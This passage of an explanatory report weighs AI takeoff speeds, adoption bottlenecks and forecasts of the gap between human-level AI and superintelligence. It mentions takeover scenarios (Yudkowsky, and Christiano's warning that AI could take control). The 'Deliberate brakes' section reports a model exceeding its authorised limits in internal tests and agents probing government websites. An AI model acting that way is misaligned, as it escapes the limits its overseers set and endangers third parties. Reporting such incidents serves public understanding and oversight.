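| US income per person over the past 150 years | 2% | 35 years |
| Jones and Tonetti: past automation continues, in 2075 | 2.5% | 28 years |
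| Jones and Tonetti: all industries improve like computers, in 2040 | 9.6% | 8 years |
| Jones: newer version of the same case, in 2040 | 13% | 6 years |
| Amodei: possible sustained growth | 10–20% | 4–7 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: if output keeps up with a century of technology in a decade | 22% | 3.5 years |
| Bayesian Investor: by 2040 | At least 30% | Under 3 years |
| Robot example with high reinvestment | 19–43% | 2–4 years |
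| Davidson and colleagues: simulation | No limit within six years | Keeps shrinking |

China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades after 1978, one of the fastest long booms in history. It relied heavily on technology that other countries had already developed. Growth of 20 per cent a year in the richest countries would be unprecedented, although 2 per cent growth was also unprecedented before the Industrial Revolution.

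The 22 per cent row assumes that output keeps pace with technology, which is doubtful. Engineers might design a century's worth of better houses, power stations and trains in ten years, but people or machines would still have to build them. Without capable robots, science could advance much faster while GDP grew at closer to its usual rate.

GDP is also a poor measure of what faster science might achieve. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) largely accepts Jones's case for slow growth, but suggests that gains such as better health could matter more to people than the effect on output. A cheap cure for diabetes could lower GDP at first, because people would stop paying for decades of treatment.

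## Why might widely available general intelligence change society gradually?

The growth estimates above assume that AI is already used for every job it can do well. First, AI companies would have to release their systems, and businesses, hospitals and courts would have to work out how to use them. Many people expect this to make the change gradual, but a gradual change can still be fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a change to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it, but the slope is too steep to ski down safely. The post discusses a 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI takes only about three years to progress smoothly from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

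### How fast is a "slow takeoff"?

Researchers use *takeoff* to mean AI's rise from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed calling a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

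Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now. Suppose growth is 3 per cent this year and then doubles every year, to 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 per cent. Output more than doubles from the second year through the fifth, and the first one-year doubling begins in the sixth, so this counts as a slow takeoff, even though the economy goes from normal to explosive growth in about five years. If growth tripled every year instead, the takeoff would be fast.

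The term "slow takeoff" has caused a lot of confusion. In *'Slow' takeoff is a terrible term for 'maybe even faster takeoff, actually'*, Raemon complains that people took it to mean a long wait for powerful AI. Christiano happened to expect both a long wait and a smooth rise, which made the two easy to mix up.

Christiano expects a smooth rise because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore first build AI that is slightly below human level but almost as useful. By the time the strongest system arrives, people will already be using its weaker predecessors everywhere, so no single step will be very large.

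So far, AI companies have released a long series of steadily better models, as this argument predicts, but world growth has not visibly changed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains why this might continue until shortly before the takeoff. If AI workers can replace people perfectly, total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100, while AI output starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold a year. The yearly totals are 100.1, 101, 110, 200 and 1,100. AI progress is smooth throughout but hard to see in the total for the first two years, and the economy never completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. On these assumptions, the takeoff is slow only if AI output grows less than about threefold a year.

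Yudkowsky rejects the whole picture. He expects growth to stay at around 5 per cent until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone, so on his view there would never be a period of spectacular growth to measure. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also questions whether GDP is the right measure, a doubt one can hold without sharing his pessimism.

### What if companies keep their best systems to themselves?

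Christiano's argument holds only if people outside the AI companies use each system before a much stronger one exists. *Lab vs. Life* points out that in *AI 2027*, superintelligence develops in relative isolation inside a research laboratory. A company that could run millions of automated researchers might prefer to use its chips to develop the next model than to sell access to the current one.

The gap between a company's newest models and those available to the public would also grow as research sped up, even if the company released models as promptly as before. If it holds each model for six months before release, the public is six months of progress behind. If AI research became ten times faster, the same delay would leave the public behind by what used to be five years of progress.

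However, *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that AI companies have strong incentives to deploy their systems across the economy, because that is one of the main ways they justify their spending. Investors might tolerate a company holding back its best model for a few months, but they would probably be less patient if it did so for several years. This incentive is therefore a good reason to doubt that a long, slow improvement would stay inside one company, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a burst of less than a year would do so.

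### AI as normal technology

The most influential case for gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They don't expect AI progress to stall, but they think people often mistake how fast AI gains abilities for how fast it changes the world.

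In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the path from one to the other into four stages. The examples in the table are his.

| Stage | Example | What takes time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Large language models | Research |
| Application | A code editor with AI built in | Turning a model into a useful and reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Learning what the tool is good for |
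| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Changing organisations, rules and laws |

A better model speeds up the first stage and perhaps the second, but it does much less for the last, partly for safety reasons. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it at a large American hospital system. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test such tools for a long time before relying on them.

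Organisations and laws can delay the adoption of technology even when everyone agrees it is better. Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the costs of not modernising it are enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that faster work may not benefit society. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read and neither side gains an advantage.

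*AI 2027* and its supporters argue that AI capable of improving itself would find ways past these obstacles. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This seems right for a hospital's approval process but less convincing for AI research itself, where most of the work takes place on the company's own computers, as earlier sections showed. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

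Their predictions about the limits of AI's abilities are less convincing. They expected that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, so this doesn't refute the prediction about persuasion, but it makes that prediction look considerably less likely to hold. The argument about slow adoption doesn't depend on it.

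### The forty-year delay for electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about forty years to reach half, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of work by the economic historian Paul David. Productivity growth in American manufacturing then rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s. David (1990) used this history to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by then.

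Electricity was slow to change manufacturing partly because factories had been laid out for steam. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long steel shaft, and the machines had to stand where belts could connect them to it. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes how small electric motors let each workbench have its own power, so owners could spread out their factories and arrange the machines in the order the work required. But to get the full benefit, they needed a new building and new ways of managing people. The IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's productivity gains had also been slow, coming only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

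However, *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that factories that adopted electricity made large gains in output and productivity. So the delay in the national figures may have arisen largely because few factories had adopted electricity, and less because adopters had to wait long for results. If AI is similar, the national statistics could look flat for years while the firms that use it well pull ahead.

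AI also reaches its users much faster than electricity did, because people can open a chatbot without rebuilding their offices. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but they think this speeds up the whole process only slightly, because the later stages still take as long as before.

### Does the current evidence fit?

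Figures from large companies fit the normal-technology view well. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Earnings are an imperfect measure, because competition can force a firm to pass its savings on to customers, but if AI had cut costs substantially, more firms would probably have concluded that it was helping.

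Adoption is slower across business as a whole. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census data reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace it would take almost ten years to reach 80 per cent. New technologies often spread faster once they are well established, so this forecast could easily be too slow.

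The clearest evidence that bottlenecks move comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Coding, releases and downloads belong to successive stages in Narayanan's table, and the gain shrinks at each stage. People still had to test the code, decide what was worth making and persuade someone to use it.

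AI has not yet had much effect on the overall economy. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts the argument that AI will change work slowly, although he rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's views on safety. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of his evidence, in May 2026 economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

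When economists first measured AI use, about 40 per cent of American adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours, according to figures cited by Narayanan. Even if AI had doubled what people got done in those hours, total output would have risen by only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent. The figures predate the coding agents of 2026, so current use is probably higher.

Averages can hide early effects on particular groups. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

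### Evidence of fast uptake

Consumers took up AI faster than almost any earlier product, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of these users were curious people trying something new, and that a year later the number had only doubled. They also point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day.

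Neither figure supports slow adoption as well as it did in 2025. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that October. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to one automatically, which suggests that people needed a product that made the choice for them rather than years to adapt. Adoption was easy in this case because chatbot users don't need anyone's permission to get a better answer. Among doctors, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

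Revenue is harder to attribute to curiosity, because customers don't pay billions of dollars for something they hardly use. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported, and perhaps to nearly $70 billion by September 2026, according to unnamed sources quoted by Axios. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July.

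Together, these two figures come to about a tenth of 1 per cent of world output. That is compatible with slow change but doesn't rule out fast change. If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would be about 1 per cent of today's world output after two years and about 9 per cent after four. Nobody has a good reason to assume it will triple for that long, though the same was true two years ago.

### Would a system that can do a whole job spread faster?

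All of this evidence is about AI that does parts of jobs. An accountant who uses such a tool has to learn what it gets wrong, check its work and fit it into a process that other people designed. The employer may have to reorganise the whole department to gain much from it. A system that could do everything an accountant does on a computer would require far less adjustment. Like a new employee, it could read the same emails, use the same software and ask colleagues when it was unsure, and companies regularly hire new employees without reorganising.

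In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The two sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", which they describe as something like humans in the cloud, with at least the abilities of top humans. Before then, people whose tasks AI takes over can usually move to tasks it can't do. Strong AGI would also be better than people at moving to those new tasks. The two sides also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, its effects won't be normal at all.

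This is a large concession here, because what this report calls human-level AI is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call strong AGI. They avoid the conclusion by doubting that such a system could be developed in a laboratory. They think AI will learn to do whole jobs only by trying to do them in the real world and learning from its failures. In that case, the slow spread of AI would hold back its abilities as well as its effects, and society would have had decades to get used to AI by the time general intelligence existed.

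The joint statement also predicted that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. The mathematical results of 2026 cast some doubt on that prediction, though mathematics needs less experience of the world than any other science. Practical jobs may be a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. In OpenAI's November report, the company's research agents, which work for expert users on its own systems, still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

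*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related criticism. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Unlike electricity, which could not redesign the factories that adopted it, human-level AI could plan its own introduction, write the software to connect itself to old systems and train the staff. New companies could also build themselves around AI from the start. If such companies had 1 per cent of an industry and their share doubled every year, they would have more than half of it within six years, however slowly their competitors changed.

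Some delays would remain even then. A court may insist on a human lawyer, and an insurer may refuse to cover an AI surgeon. AI workers would also be scarce at first. By Chan and colleagues' central estimate, all of OpenAI's chips together could do the work of about 20 million researchers. If a billion people do work that human-level AI could take over, matching them would require fifty times as much computing power, which would take more than three years to build at the recent growth rate of AI chips. Better software could shorten that wait considerably.

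### Deliberate brakes

Criminals face fewer of these delays than companies do. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisational change before using AI to cause harm. Dangerous uses could therefore spread faster than useful ones, which is one reason developers and governments may choose to slow things down.

In September 2026, OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Astra only to a limited group of organisations, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. The public did not wait long for a newer model, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

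OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, until late August. In September, the Associated Press reported a wider training pause affecting OpenAI's most capable models, after the company's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

Restricted release and a training pause both make the strongest general intelligence less widely available while they last, but they have opposite effects on how abruptly society changes. A pause stops the best systems from improving, so everyone else has time to catch up. Restricted release lets research continue while the public waits, so a larger jump may follow when the company releases something. It could also leave a few organisations with much better AI than everyone else, a situation that Christiano assumes won't last.

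Several industry leaders want to pace AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing. Pachocki wrote the same month that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that the world needed broader interventions. Chan and colleagues suggest a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities and international agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind.

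There is much less agreement outside this group. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to strong restrictions for a different reason. Limits on what companies may release affect everyone who would have used AI well, and may not keep it from the people they are meant to stop. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the best models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen defences such as cybersecurity, though they see value in short delays that give defenders early access to a new model. If rivals are only months behind, a company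 acting alone can't give defenders much more time than that.

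## How soon after human-level AI do forecasters expect superintelligence?

Many people forecast when human-level AI will arrive, but far fewer forecast how long superintelligence would take after that. Estimates of this gap range from a few months to more than thirty years. Nobody can check them until a human-level system exists, so for now we can judge them only by the reasons behind them and by how well the same people have predicted earlier advances in AI.

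### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It mostly avoids the term AGI, because people define it differently, and forecasts more precise milestones instead:

- *Automated Coder*: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
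- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- *Artificial superintelligence*: AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Human-level AI would probably arrive after the Automated Coder and before Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Measuring from the Automated Coder therefore overstates the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, and measuring from Top-Expert-Dominating AI understates it.

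*AI 2027* predicted that AI would pass human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The same group's December 2025 model was slower. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives its central dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, a little over three years apart.

The gap grew mainly because the forecasters changed how they estimated the feedback from better research taste. In the original forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30 per cent less time than the one before. In the AI Futures Project's new model, with median settings and no help from extra chips or better coding, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. Some simulations still go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration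 fades until the company gets more compute.

With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43 per cent chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 per cent in his own forecast, mostly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and building chips. He also thought companies with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs less compute.

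The August 2026 update added retraining time to the model. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also made two corrections by hand. In three-quarters of his simulations, he capped the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at two, five or ten years, to allow for AI's help with hardware. In a quarter of them, he also set a minimum of six months, in case some steps in research can't be hurried. These numbers are guesses, so much of the forecast still depends on judgement.

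### The November revision

The group brought its forecasts forward sharply on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
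| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Human level, mid-2027 | Superintelligence, early 2028 | Less than a year |
| Model's central dates, December 2025 | Automated Coder, May 2031 | Superintelligence, July 2034 | About 3 years |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, 2027 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, 35–65% before 2028 | Quite possibly months |

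The last row implies a short gap between the two milestones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75 per cent chance of the researcher by the end of 2027 and a 50 per cent chance of the expert-level system by the same date. They must then think that, if the researcher arrives by the end of 2027, there is a two-in-three chance that the expert-level system does too. Superintelligence would be a further step beyond the expert-level system.

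The main reason for the revision was METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from these estimates that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

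Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in September. The company's unreleased models account for part of the difference. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its earlier rate. Adding the latest internal models makes that argument much harder to defend, and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

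This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is accelerating AI progress, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation. In the simple feedback model used earlier, a 1.7-fold speed-up corresponds to a *k* of about 0.4. That is well above the 0.1 to 0.2 implied by Naam's estimate, but well below 1, where the feedback would sustain itself. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

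Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI. The length of the tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, and METR investigated only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they looked at.

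### How have the earlier forecasts fared?

In August the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027* on average, but the results varied widely between measures. A commenter on the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level in an earlier assessment by the group. Another replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. The scenario also had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

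The group's dates have moved a long way in both directions. With Lifland's median settings, its 2025 models put full coding automation about five years later than *AI 2027* had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date earlier again, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder going from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, three methods gave similar dates for that milestone, which the forecasters said made them somewhat more confident. Three months later, Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

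The group deserves credit for publishing and explaining these changes, but a forecast that can move by three years after one report is not precise. The record also covers only the period before full automation, so we can't use it to judge how well the group forecasts the gap.

### What do surveys of researchers find?

AI researchers as a whole have expected a much longer gap. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years, and a 50 per cent chance within thirty. That starting point is more advanced than human-level AI in the sense used here, which should have made the estimates shorter.

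The same survey asked about the pace of technology in general. The median estimates were a 20 per cent chance that it would increase dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of human-level AI, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. Both medians were unchanged in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 299 researchers about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. About 29 per cent thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 47 per cent thought it was unlikely to be, and the rest put the chance at about even.

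The newest survey in the series dates from December 2024, although AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Its headline dates are for human-level AI, not superintelligence. The median was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When researchers were asked when AI could automate every occupation, the date was 2098. If a change of wording can move the answer by 56 years, a median that distinguishes between superintelligence arriving two years and thirty years after human-level AI deserves only modest weight. About one in ten of those invited responded, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less.

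In a smaller, more recent survey, from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent of them said AGI already exists, while only 6 per cent said the same of superintelligence. The others in that 22 per cent think we are already in the period between the two. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that just over half of the researchers think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 70 per cent think superintelligence does. So at least roughly one in six think that AGI can be reached without a fundamental breakthrough but that getting from there to superintelligence will take one.

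### Inside and outside the laboratories

Surveys like these give little idea of why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

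Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 of the interviews included some technical scepticism about explosive growth, most often because of limited compute. These figures don't measure how many interviewees expected an intelligence explosion, because a person can take the risk seriously and still think it unlikely.

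The clearest division was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often thought it would take new ideas. One former company researcher said that people inside had heard many arguments for why progress would stop and seen them turn out wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot.

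Both groups have reasons to be biased. Companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress and need to impress investors, while academics see less of the latest work. Field and colleagues also didn't choose their participants at random. They invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews are therefore much better evidence of why the groups disagree than of how common each view is.

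Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas, and many of them expected the latter to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. If the student is right, AI could take over most of the work at an AI company long before superintelligence arrives.

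### Named positions

Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is among those who expect the shortest gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. He thinks researchers have spent ten years announcing limits to current methods that were later overcome. He takes seriously two remaining weaknesses, that AI learns poorly on the job and that it needs far more data than people do. But he thinks AI might automate most research before either is fixed, and that the faster research would then help fix both.

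Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who both co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, are more cautious. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the paper describes a year's worth of advances in weeks as one scenario, but calls an intelligence explosion far from certain. They argue that governments should prepare because there would be little time to react, an argument that doesn't require the explosion to be the most likely outcome.

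The most surprising forecast comes from Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of a "slow takeoff". Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, said AI could take control within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. This is consistent with his earlier view that AI's rise would be smooth. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

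Sam Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* is the best-known description of a comfortable transition. He wrote that the takeoff had already started, but that people would get used to each advance as it came. He also thought AI might one day do a decade of research in a year or even a month, so "gentle" describes how the change would feel more than how fast it would be. In November 2026 he called for limits on AI's lead over people, which suggests he no longer expects the transition to stay gentle without intervention.

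Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away. He also doubted that it would cause a sudden jump in economic growth, because automation has been speeding up work for centuries and even computers didn't produce one. This is one of the few sceptical views that concern what happens after AGI.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, mostly object to the earlier step of reaching human-level AI. LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a good model of the physical world. Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with other methods to reason reliably, and he dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*.

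If they are right, human-level AI will take longer to arrive, but the gap after it could still be short. Kokotajlo suggests that a later arrival might make the gap shorter, because companies would have far more chips by then. So people who expect AGI late may still expect superintelligence to follow it quickly.

Forecasters who agree on a starting point still disagree about the strength of the feedback loop. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls the loop's strength one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he writes that nobody knows what happens when a company has far more talent than compute, so progress "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". Progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, which reflects much the same uncertainty.

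### Which forecasts can we score, and when?

The first forecasts that can be tested are for the end of 2026, but they concern progress towards human-level AI rather than the time from there to superintelligence. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the longest task that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median forecasts therefore implied almost no further progress in the nearly eight months that remained.

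Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is the next that can be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the prediction precise enough to test, and concludes that it is unlikely to come true. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Altman has said the company may completely fail to do so.

The end of 2027 is the most important date, because the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts cover two milestones on the way to superintelligence: a Superhuman AI Researcher and AI that matches top experts in most other fields. If the first arrives in 2027, the case for a short gap will look much stronger if the second follows within months, and much weaker if it still hasn't arrived a year or two later. It will be hard to tell when the first milestone has been reached, because a company is unlikely to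 dismiss all its researchers to test whether it could manage without them. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a long pause would leave them untested.
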